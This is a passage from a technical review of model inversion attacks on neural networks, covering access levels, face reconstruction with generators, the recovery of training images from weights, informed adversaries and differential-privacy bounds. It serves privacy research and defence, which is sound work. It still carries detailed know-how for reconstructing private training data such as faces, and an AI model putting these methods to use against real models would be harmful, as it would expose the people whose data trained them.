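# Model inversion attacks on neural networks: reconstruction quality and attack cost

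## What model inversion is and what the attacker needs

A model inversion attack uses a trained neural network to reconstruct what its training data looked like. Face recognition is the usual example. A company trains a network on photographs of a few hundred people and keeps the photographs private. An attacker obtains the network, or only permission to send it pictures, and uses that access to reconstruct a picture of one of those people. Researchers call the network under attack the target model and its training data the private data.

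Research on model inversion began in 2014 with an attack on a medical dosing formula and has since spread to images, text and graphs. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) that they later extended to April 2026, covers more than 130 papers. Faces remain the usual benchmark, so most of what is known about the quality of reconstructions and the resources these attacks require comes from experiments on faces.

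### From pixels to confidence

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For a face recogniser the classes are people. The image enters as a long list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three if it is in colour). Each layer of the network multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $o$ into confidence, the probability that the network gives each class $c$:

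$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Each confidence lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 0, the confidences are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, and the network predicts the first class. If the first logit doubles to 10, its confidence rises only to 0.9996. When a confidence is already close to 1, even large differences in logits barely change it.

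During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead calculates how a small change in each pixel's brightness would change the network's confidence for person 17. These values form the gradient with respect to the input, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Shifting every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates produces an image with higher confidence for person 17, and the attacker can repeat this step as often as they like.

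### Three levels of access

That calculation requires the weights. An attacker who has them, along with the network's architecture, has white-box access and can run the target model on his own machine without limit. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, consider white-box access a reasonable assumption because hackers steal models, companies leak them, a malicious cloud provider could copy one, and phones that unlock by face recognition store such a model.

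An attacker with black-box access sends inputs and receives only the confidence scores, while one with label-only access receives only the predicted class. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses these definitions for attacks on image classifiers, but some authors, including Fang and colleagues, call both kinds of access "black-box".

The levels of access differ in how much the attacker learns from a single input. With white-box access, the attacker can compute which direction to change every pixel at once. With confidence scores, they can see whether a change helped, for example when a score rises from 0.031 to 0.034. With only a label, they learn nothing from most small changes, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the boundary between two classes. Attackers without white-box access also have a query budget,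 the number of inputs they may send, and online prediction services commonly charge by the query. White-box attackers are limited by computing time.

In published results, attacks with less access to the model sometimes do better. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that some black-box and label-only attacks have outperformed older white-box attacks, but only on low-resolution images. The paper predicts that newer high-resolution white-box attacks will outperform them.

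### A warfarin dose and forty faces

The first model inversion attack, described in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), targeted a linear formula rather than a neural network. The formula suggests a starting dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's background, medical history and variants of two genes. The attacker wanted to learn the patient's variant of one of these genes. He already knew the patient's actual stable dose, some demographic facts such as age and height, how common each attribute is in the population, and how large the formula's errors typically are.

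The method is close to brute force. The attacker runs the formula with each possible variant of the gene and weights the result by how well the predicted dose matches the real one and by how common such a patient would be. He then adds up the weights across the possible values of anything else he doesn't know and picks the variant with the greatest total.

For the gene VKORC1, guessing the most common variant is right 36% of the time. The attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than that, and about 5 points less accurate than a model the researchers trained on the real data to predict the variant. For the other gene, CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the model trained for the task did better than guessing. On VKORC1, the attack was only about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. Most of its gain therefore came from the general relation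 between gene and dose, which the formula encodes for everybody, and little came from any one patient's presence in the data.

Trying every value works for a gene with three variants but is infeasible for a photograph, even a small greyscale one with 10,304 pixels. A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* replaced enumeration with gradient descent on the pixels. The algorithm starts from an image of zeros and takes up to 5,000 small steps to minimize one minus the target model's confidence in the chosen person. It stops early if 100 steps bring no improvement, and returns the best image it found.

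They tested the attack on a database of black-and-white photographs of 40 people, with ten photographs per person, and used seven of each ten for training. The three target models were small even for the time.

| Target model | Hidden layers | Classification error | Average steps | Average attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | none | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | one (3,000 units) | 4.2% | 3,096 | about 21 minutes |
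| Stacked denoising autoencoder | two (1,000 and 300 units) | 3.3% | 4,729 | about 11 minutes |

To judge the results, the researchers showed crowd workers a reconstruction next to five real faces and asked them to pick the match or say that the person was absent. When the person was present, workers found the right face up to 87% of the time for softmax regression. The other two networks gave a faint outline and a blur, and workers did worse with them, though still much better than chance. The attack on softmax regression therefore produced the best faces with by far the least computation, and softmax regression was also the least accurate classifier. The blurry reconstructions evidently did not result from too few steps.

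Fredrikson and colleagues also estimated how long the attack would take without access to the weights. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about two queries per pixel, or some 20,600 queries per step. At 70 milliseconds per query, reconstructing one face from either of the larger networks would take an estimated 50 to 80 days. For the multilayer perceptron, that is roughly 64 million queries.

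They also found that rounding the confidence to the nearest 0.05 stopped the black-box attack on softmax regression from producing a recognisable face, and concluded that one can avoid attacks of this kind with negligible loss of utility. They acknowledged that they had not tried an attack adapted to the rounding. Later work casts doubt on their conclusion. Liu and Zhu report an attack that uses only the predicted label, without any confidence values, and that succeeded in 63% of cases against a compressed iris recogniser. They counted only images that both the target model and an independent network assigned to the right person.

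### Why the method failed on deeper networks

The 2015 attack failed on modern networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, ran it with full white-box access against three deep face recognisers. Its attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second network trained on the same people assigns to the person under attack, was 0% on all three. The reconstructions were visually meaningless patterns, although the target models classified them as the right person.

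In a sense the search had succeeded, since it optimised only for high confidence. A deep network assigns high confidence in person 17 to an enormous number of pixel combinations, hardly any of which are faces, and nothing in the loss favours the ones that are. The loss is also non-convex, meaning it has many separate valleys, and descent tends to end in the nearest one. Softmax regression probably avoided this problem because it has no hidden layers. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of pixels, so the gradient is a blend of one template per person, and for neatly aligned photographs those templates look roughly like faces.

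For the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, which most later attacks share, the attacker also needs public data, meaning other data of the same kind as the private data. Photographs of strangers are enough. The attacker uses them to train a generator, or downloads one. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image. In the notation of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the generator $G$ turns the latent vector $z$ into the image $G(z)$, and the attacker adjusts $z$ rather than the pixels until the target model assigns $G(z)$ to the chosen class. The result tends to look like a face, although it may be the wrong person's.

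### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by their inputs and outputs. Model inversion belongs with the attacks that go from a model to its data, some of which are closely related to it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines membership inference as determining whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. The attacker does not reconstruct any data.

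Model extraction, or model stealing, copies the target model's behaviour, usually by training a substitute on its answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Model Inversion Attacks* that this harms the model's owner first. An attacker can also use the stolen copy to help carry out model inversion.

Gradient inversion is an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and send each other weight gradients instead of their data. An eavesdropper uses those gradients to try to recover the specific images they were computed from. In model inversion, the attacker starts with a trained network and usually tries to reconstruct an image that resembles a class as a whole.

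Verbatim extraction gets a language model to output passages of its training text word for word. Because the model already produces text, the attacker mostly has to find the right prompt and recognise which output is memorised. To invert an image classifier, which outputs only scores, the attacker has to construct the image.

### The standard laboratory setting

Nearly all experiments on faces take their private data from FaceScrub, which has photographs of 530 celebrities, or from CelebA, which has 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Researchers often use only part of CelebA. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their target models on 30,000 images of 1,000 people and drew the public data from images of the other people in the dataset. More recent work tends to take its public data from a different source, either FFHQ, which has high-quality portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr,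 or MetFaces, which has faces from works of art. This makes the attack harder because the public images no longer match the private ones in style, cropping and background.

*MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a toolbox that reimplements twelve attacks and seven defences under common conditions. Its main comparisons use FFHQ images to attack models trained on FaceScrub, with five reconstructions per person. Most attacks work on images of 64 by 64 pixels, and newer ones on 224 by 224.

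In this setting, the "private" photographs are publicly available, so researchers can compare a reconstruction with the real person or train a second network to score it. A real attacker cannot check his results this way. He is also unlikely to know how the owner cropped and aligned the training images. Struppek and colleagues assume that an attacker has a rough idea, but think he could also find suitable settings by trial and error.

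A low success rate in a model inversion attack can mean that the network leaks little, or only that nobody has yet attacked it well enough. To tell these apart, defenders need to know how much more an attacker would have recovered with a better search or with more time, computation or queries. The 2015 method had 0% attack accuracy on the most advanced of the three networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked, but their own attack, which used a generator, reached 46% on the same network. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind with far stronger attacks. Simple changes to the attack raised the measured leakage on FaceScrub by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, with the largest increases among the defences that had reported the strongest privacy.

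## Whether a training example, a class likeness or a feature is recovered

The attack on the warfarin formula recovered a gene variant, and the attacks on face recognisers recovered faces. None of these attacks produced a patient's full record or a photograph from the training set. Researchers call both kinds of attack model inversion, so the claim that an attack "reconstructs training data" can mean different things. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the records in the private data and $\hat{x}$ the attacker's reconstruction.

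- The attacker recovers a training example if $d(\hat{x}, x_i) \le \eta$ for some record $x_i$. Here $d$ is a distance between images, and $\eta$ is a threshold fixed beforehand.
- The attacker recovers a class likeness if $\hat{x}$ has the features typical of class $c$. It need not resemble any single record.
- The attacker recovers a feature, or attribute, if they learn $\Psi(x_i)$, where the function $\Psi$ picks out one aspect of a record, such as a gene variant or the digits on a licence plate. The rest of $\hat{x}$ may be wrong.

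Bourne and Allison (2026) introduce the symbol $\Psi$ in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* and leave the choice of aspect to whoever assesses the risk. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) likewise call the choice of distance and threshold a policy question that depends on how much leakage would seriously harm the person concerned. Whatever the target, an attack demonstrates a leak only if it does better than a guess made without the network, as the warfarin attack did for one of its two genes.

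### One person, one breed, one photograph

When a class represents one person, a likeness is already a serious leak, because a reconstruction can differ from every photograph of that person and still let a stranger identify them.

When a class is a dog breed, a good likeness of it reveals almost nothing private, because anyone can look up what a poodle looks like. To cause harm, an attack would have to recover a particular training photograph or a detail in one, such as the house number behind the dog. Attack accuracy can still be as high for a breed as for a class that represents one person, because it measures only whether the evaluation classifier assigns the reconstruction to the target class.

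Having only one training image in a class partly removes the difference between recovering an example and recovering a likeness. If the photograph shows a woman in sunglasses, the sunglasses are typical of the class in the training data but not of the woman. The network may also have learned just enough to tell her from everybody else, so the reconstruction could have her sunglasses but a chin unlike hers. To show that an attack recovered the photograph itself, one would look for details that a generator is unlikely to produce by chance, such as the wallpaper pattern.

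### What an ideal attack recovers

Struppek and colleagues define an ideal model inversion attack in terms of features that people can recognise. For faces, these include hair colour, wrinkles and the distance between the pupils, but not background or clothing. Let $\mathcal{F}_c$ be the distribution of such features in class $c$. The attacker attacks an ideal classifier using an ideal generator $G$, trained on public data with roughly the same features as the private data. The attacker searches for the latent vector $z^*$ whose image $G(z^*)$ scores highest for class $c$. In an ideal attack, the features of $G(z^*)$ match $\mathcal{F}_c$.

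This condition does not involve any training image. Struppek and colleagues state that their attacker does not aim to recreate the original data, and they require the public and private images to share features but not style. Exact recovery was probably impossible in their experiments because their generator produces faces with backgrounds, while the private photographs are cropped too closely to show any.

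The definition passes over one difficulty. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier's confidence in class $c$, given features $f$, is

$$p(c \mid f) = \frac{p(f \mid c)\,p(c)}{p(f)}$$

The class score that the attack maximizes is highest for features that are much more common in the class than elsewhere, which are not always the typical ones. If only one person in the dataset has a scar, a prominent scar raises that person's score, while getting an ordinary nose right adds little. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with real classifiers, which need to learn only the combinations of features that no other class shares. Even a perfect search could therefore return a partial likeness.

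### A stricter standard

In their systematisation *SoK* (USENIX Security, 2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues define data reconstruction as recovering the whole training set. The attacker has the target model and some specified extra knowledge, and must output a dataset the same size as the original. Without the size limit, an attacker could include the private images simply by outputting every possible image. The attacker may generate extra candidates and keep the best, but must not use any information about the training data to choose them.

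A reconstruction is exact under a distance $\mu$ if its distance to the training set is zero, and $(\varepsilon, \mu)$-approximate if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$. For distances between individual images, Wen and colleagues pair each reconstruction with the nearest training image and average the distances. An attacker could get a perfect average by outputting the same training image every time, so Wen and colleagues also report coverage, the share of training images that are the nearest match for at least one reconstruction.

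They tested ten attacks, and none reconstructed an image exactly. Their CelebA results also show that coverage can mislead. With 1,000 training images, the pixel-based attack from 2015 reached 100% coverage, although its output had almost no structural similarity to the photographs (0.014 on a scale where 1 means identical). This is probably the single-image case again. If each person has one photograph and the match must come from the same class, every attack automatically gets full coverage.

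With 20,000 images, how much of the training set an attack covers depends on the distance measure. When images were matched by structural similarity, the 2015 attack covered 55% of the training set and the 2019 attack with a generator covered 38%. When they were matched by mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixels, the attacks covered 10% and 32%. For most attacks, coverage fell as the training set grew, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that current attacks capture general information about the data rather than individual samples.

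### Solving for the training images

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered individual training images using only the network's weights. Their networks sorted images into two classes, labelled $y_i = +1$ and $y_i = -1$, according to the sign of a single output $\Phi(\theta; x)$, where $\theta$ denotes all the weights.

The method rests on an existing theorem about what happens when training continues after the network already classifies every example correctly. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle. For certain architectures and infinitesimally small training steps, they settle where the optimality conditions (known as KKT conditions) of a particular problem hold. The problem is to find the smallest weights for which $y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1$ for every training example. Those conditions include

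$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at example $x_i$. Its coefficient $\lambda_i$ is zero unless the example lies on the margin, where $y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is 1. So the trained weights are a weighted sum of gradients, and only the examples the network classifies least confidently contribute.

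The attacker knows $\theta$ and solves for the images and coefficients. They start from random images, at least twice as many as they think the training set contains, and label half $+1$ and half $-1$. Gradient descent then adjusts the images and coefficients to make the two sides of the equation agree as closely as possible, with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the normal range.

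The formula gives one equation per weight. One target model had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 500 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels from the CIFAR-10 dataset. That gives about 4.07 million equations for 1.54 million unknown pixel values.

In a toy example with 20 points on a circle, the method recovered all 20. Ordinary model inversion, which pushes the output as high or as low as possible, found 7. On networks trained with 500 photographs or 500 handwritten digits, the method recovered dozens of images that were slightly noisy but recognisably the originals, while ordinary inversion gave blurry class representatives. This makes sense because ordinary inversion looks for inputs with extreme outputs, and the images on the margin have the least extreme outputs in the training set.

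Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with 1,000 candidates each, then picked those images as the best reconstructions by comparing the candidates with the training images. An attacker cannot make that comparison, and the rule of Wen and colleagues forbids it. The experiment shows that the weights contain the images, but not that an attacker could find the good reconstructions among 100,000 candidates.

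*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, but only on images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all attacks of this family work only on simple networks trained on at most a few thousand examples.

### When the equations have other solutions

Haim and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why the search ends at real training images, since nothing guarantees a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that the solution is far from unique.

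Their argument uses the structure of ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit is either off or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. As long as the same units stay on, the gradient has the form $Ax + b$, where $A$ and $b$ are fixed. Take a training image $x$ with coefficient $\lambda$ and replace it with two images, $x + v$ and $x - v$, each with coefficient $\lambda/2$. Their joint contribution is

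$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(A(x+v)+b\big) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(A(x-v)+b\big) = \lambda(Ax+b)$$

which is exactly what $x$ contributed alone. The false pair therefore satisfies the equation as well as the true image does. Merging works too. Two images with the same label and the same active units can give way to a weighted average of the two.

Refael and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, the false images can lie any distance apart if the training images leave some direction of pixel space unused, such as a pixel that is black in every image. Any training set with fewer images than pixel values per image leaves such a direction. A set of 500 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each meets this condition, although the network that Haim and colleagues attacked had an extra layer.

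Two experiments tested whether the search ends up at false solutions. In one, the training data were 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. The researchers started the attack from spheres of various radii to imitate attackers who know more or less about where the data lie. The reconstructions moved further from the true points as the starting radius moved away from 1, but the final loss was between 330 and 332 in every run, so an attacker could not have used it to tell a good run from a bad one.

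The other experiment used the CIFAR-10 network from 2022. Refael and colleagues adjusted the constants in its first layer so that it behaved exactly like a network trained on images with a fixed amount added to every pixel. They then ran the attack without the penalty on pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed vague traces of a few training images and looked like averages of several, as expected from the merging argument. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely.

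The optimality conditions alone are not enough, because the attacker also needs to know roughly where the data lie. This requirement is easy to meet for photographs, since the range of pixel values is widely known. Refael and colleagues propose shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but concede that an attacker might infer the data domain from the model. A product that uses such a network must also apply the shift to each new picture, so an attacker who obtains the whole product could probably find the shift in it.

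They also conclude that longer training makes a network less vulnerable, because the false solutions can then lie further away. Haim and colleagues had instead observed that more training gave better reconstructions. The two findings are compatible if an attacker who knows the pixel range rarely reaches the distant solutions. The experiments with spheres and shifted pixels varied the attacker's knowledge but not the length of training, so they do not resolve the disagreement.

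### An attacker who knows every record but one

Balle and colleagues assume an informed adversary who knows the weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and who tries to reconstruct the missing record. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but the assumption is useful because a defence that holds against this adversary also holds against anyone who knows less.

For simple models such as logistic regression, an attacker who knows every training record but one can find the missing record with algebra. At the end of training, the gradients of all the records' losses sum to zero, so the missing record's gradient must be minus the sum of the known ones. If the model has an intercept (a constant term), the attacker can solve this equation exactly for the record, whether or not the model overfits.

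Attacking a neural network takes more work. The attacker trains thousands of substitute networks, each on the known records plus one different extra image. They then train another network to predict the extra image from a substitute's weights, and apply it to the target model's weights. Balle and colleagues compared the error of each reconstruction with that of the closest image the attacker already had. A reconstruction with a lower error must contain information from the target model.

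| Attack setting | Mean squared error, handwritten digits | Mean squared error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image already available | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Weights and initial weights known | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Only logits available | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Initial weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack worked even though the target models barely overfitted, and it worked on a CIFAR-10 model with 50,000 other training images. On the digits, it needed about 8,000 substitute networks before its reconstructions were more accurate than the closest available image. It failed when the attacker did not know the random initial weights, even with five million substitute networks. This limits the threat only partly, because many developers start training from a public model whose weights anyone can download.

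### A numerical bound under differential privacy

The informed adversary makes it possible to state a guarantee against every attack, including ones nobody has invented. Let $D_-$ be the known records, $Z$ the missing one, drawn from a distribution $\pi$ that the attacker knows, and $M$ a training algorithm with some randomness. Balle and colleagues call $M$ $(\eta, \gamma)$-reconstruction robust if every attack $R$ and every $D_-$ satisfy

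$$\Pr\big[d(Z, R(\theta)) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma, \qquad \theta = M(D_- \cup \{Z\})$$

This means that no attacker gets within distance $\eta$ of the missing record with probability above $\gamma$. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) cautions that $\eta$ and $\gamma$ may mean little by themselves, because they depend heavily on the data and the distance measure. One has to compare $\gamma$ with $\kappa$, the success rate of the best guess made without the network.

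Differential privacy connects the two. A training algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Suppose someone trained the network with a dummy in place of the missing record. The network would then contain nothing about that record, and the attacker would succeed with probability at most $\kappa$. Swapping the real record back in can multiply this by at most $e^\varepsilon$, which gives

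$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^\varepsilon$$

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photographed car with a four-digit licence plate. If all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, $\kappa$ is 0.0001. The attacker then reads the plate correctly with probability at most 0.027% when $\varepsilon = 1$ and at most 0.55% when $\varepsilon = 4$. At $\varepsilon = 9.2$ the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees any protection.

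The bound also depends on what the attacker already knows. If they have narrowed the plate down to ten candidates, $\kappa$ is 0.1, and at $\varepsilon = 4$ the formula gives 5.46, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Hayes and colleagues derived a much tighter bound for DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum, and its privacy guarantee allows a tiny extra probability $\delta$ on top of the factor $e^\varepsilon$. Hayes and colleagues considered an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step and has to choose among ten candidates.

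At $\varepsilon = 4$, the attacker's probability of success is at most about 20% if each training step uses 1% of the data, and at most about 35% if each step uses 99%. Actual attacks succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, close to these bounds. The risk of reconstruction therefore depends on more than $\varepsilon$.

Protection against reconstruction can also reduce accuracy less than protection against membership inference, where the attacker only has to choose between two possibilities. On CIFAR-10, Hayes and colleagues reached 62% test accuracy with $\varepsilon = 1$, 89% with $\varepsilon = 10$ and 94% without differential privacy. They retrained only the last layer of an existing network that had been trained on a large public dataset.

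A limit on the chance of a near-exact match suits licence plates better than faces, because even a partial reconstruction of a face may be harmful. Bourne and Allison instead bound the average error of any reconstruction, as a fraction of the error from guessing the average image. A ratio of 1 means that training revealed nothing useful beyond the general distribution of the data. To derive the bound, they combine a limit on how many bits training can reveal about one record with an estimate of how unpredictable such records are. The error can be measured in pixels, perceptual features or a chosen attribute. On CelebA and three other image datasets, the bound still guarantees some error at values of $\varepsilon$ above 10, which practitioners consider weak privacy.

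These guarantees each cover one record, but a face usually appears in many. The target models that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2019 had about 30 photographs per person. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 for each photograph, the factor for all 30 together is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, so the simple bound gives no meaningful protection to the face they share. A developer could treat all of a person's photographs as a single record and require a small $\varepsilon$ for that record, but the network would then have to behave almost the same whether or not the person was in the training data, and so could not learn to recognise them.

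## Visualising and inverting features without a generative prior

The 2015 attack on face recognisers adjusted pixels to raise the network's confidence. Interpretability researchers already used this kind of search, called activation maximisation, to see what a network had learned. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. Most techniques for getting a recognisable picture out of a deep network come from research on activation maximisation.

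### Maximising one activation

A unit is one of the detectors in a layer, such as the one that produces the logit for "balloon". Activation maximisation looks for the image $x$ that gives unit $u$ the highest activation $a_u(x)$, minus a penalty $R(x)$ for looking unlike a photograph:

$$J(x) = a_u(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the pixels along the gradient of $J$. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a version with momentum for a closely related search:

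$$s \leftarrow m s + \eta \nabla_x J(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + s$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $s$ is a running sum of past gradients, each multiplied by $m = 0.9$ at every step. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to ten times their initial size. If it flips back and forth, successive gradients mostly cancel.

Without a penalty, this search produces noise on a deep network because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the logit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and the balloon logit changes by 0.01 on average for each unit of change in a value. Shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit then increases it by about 15. That can take "balloon" from 5 points behind its only serious rival to 10 points ahead, with a confidence of 0.99995, and a person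 would barely notice the difference. Drawing a balloon would also raise the logit, but it requires large, coordinated changes across thousands of pixels.

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) measured how little information such images contain. They generated images from a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, trained a new network on those images alone, and tested it on real photographs. Images generated without a penalty were noise. The original network classified them correctly, but the new network trained on them was right only 13.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

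### Hand-made remedies and their costs

The oldest remedy is a smoothness penalty, usually total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

With $\beta = 1$, one jump of 1 has the same penalty as ten steps of 0.1, so the penalty doesn't discourage sharp jumps, and Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 1 for the jump and 0.1 in total for the ten steps. The spikes disappeared, but real edges blurred and the image looked washed out.

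Another remedy is to shift the image a few pixels in a random direction before computing the gradient at each step. A fine checkerboard that raises the score in one position tends to lower it one pixel over, so its contributions cancel over many steps, while a broad shape remains. The shifts also make the search less steady and weaken real fine texture along with the noise.

A Fourier parametrisation describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. The algorithm typically scales a wave that repeats $f$ times across the image by $1/f$, which roughly matches how photographs distribute their contrast. In plain gradient descent this factor applies twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to pixels, so a wave with 50 repeats changes 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with one. This delays the noise, but a long enough run can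 still produce the same fine patterns.

All three remedies encode somebody's general idea of a photograph. DeepInversion, the method of Yin and colleagues, instead uses information that the network itself carries. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training and store running averages of their mean and variance. These averages stay in the finished network, so anyone with white-box access can read them. DeepInversion keeps the smoothness penalty and adds a term that pulls the activations of the synthetic images towards the stored values $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l^2$ in every such layer $l$:

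$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \big\|\mu_l(\hat{x})-\bar\mu_l\big\|_2+\sum_l\big\|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})-\bar\sigma_l^2\big\|_2$$

In the CIFAR-10 test, pixel penalties raised the new network's accuracy from 13.6% to 36.6%, and matching the statistics raised it to 84.2%. The original network scored 92.3%. Yin and colleagues also generated images from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested whether other networks recognised them.

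| Network classifying the images | With statistics matching | Pixel penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

The right-hand column shows that the target model's own confidence can be a misleading measure of an attack's success. The source network classified all of those images as the intended class, but VGG-11 did so for only one in fifteen.

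DeepInversion needs a network with batch normalisation and a lot of computation. Generating 215,000 ImageNet images took 2,800 GPU-hours, or about 47 seconds per image. Starting at half the resolution cut this to 4 to 5 seconds. The backgrounds were simplified and similar across images, with plain green for grass and blue for ocean.

### What a visualisation reveals about the training data

The stored statistics are averages over the whole training set, so they help make an image plausible but cannot identify any single record. DeepInversion recovers a likeness of the class, which can include the object's usual surroundings. The synthetic balloons had clouds around them, and the volcanoes had forest below. If all the private photographs of one class came from the same hospital ward, a visualisation might well show the ward.

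Such pictures can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues built a six-unit "fooling circuit" into a standard network, Inception-V1. One unit is a small classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from synthetic visualisations with 99.5% accuracy. For photographs, the circuit passes on the normal signal, such as the one for feathers. For synthetic images, it switches to a different signal, so that visualising the feather unit yields a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Manipulating every unit in the last layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

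Few owners would sabotage their own network like this, so the test on an unmodified Inception-V1 matters more. Geirhos and colleagues visualised each class, fed the images back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from real photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, a synthetic cat was no more similar to real cats than a photograph of some other class was. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualisations therefore reach a high class score largely through different activations from those that photographs produce. DeepInversion would probably do better on this test, because it constrains the activations in intermediate layers.

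Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for a general neural network, knowing which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are, isn't enough to reliably predict its other activations. Any prediction method can be wrong on some input by at least half the range between the two values, and always guessing the midpoint does no worse. This is a demanding standard because it covers the worst possible input, and a visualisation could still help with most photographs. But the result applies directly to model inversion, which also searches only for the input that maximises a class score. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

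### Inverting a feature vector

Inverting a feature vector means recovering the input that produced it. The feature vector $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$ is the list of all activations that an input $x_0$ caused in some layer. The result can be compared with $x_0$, whereas visualising a unit shows what excites it and has no original for comparison. The input need not come from the training data. Companies and hospitals store or share such vectors, often called embeddings, in the belief that nobody can read them, and an attacker tries to recover what they describe.

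Mahendran and Vedaldi search for the image whose features match best:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda R(x)$$

They applied this to every layer of an AlexNet-type network, an early deep image classifier. From the convolutional layers they recovered faithful copies of the photograph, which grew fuzzier with depth. From the last layers they recovered the right parts in the wrong arrangement, such as several flamingos at different positions and sizes.

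An image could match the original's features closely without looking like it. With a weak smoothness penalty, the average feature error at the last layer was 5.3%, but the result barely resembled a natural image. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the error rose to 8.5%, but the image became easier to interpret. Many different images produce nearly the same 1,000 logits, and the penalty determines which of them the search returns.

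### Training a decoder instead

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to turn feature vectors back into images. They ran ImageNet photographs through the target network and trained the decoder to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original. The output that minimises this error is the average of all images that could have produced the vector:

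$$\hat{f}(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[x \mid \Phi(x)=\Phi_0\big]$$

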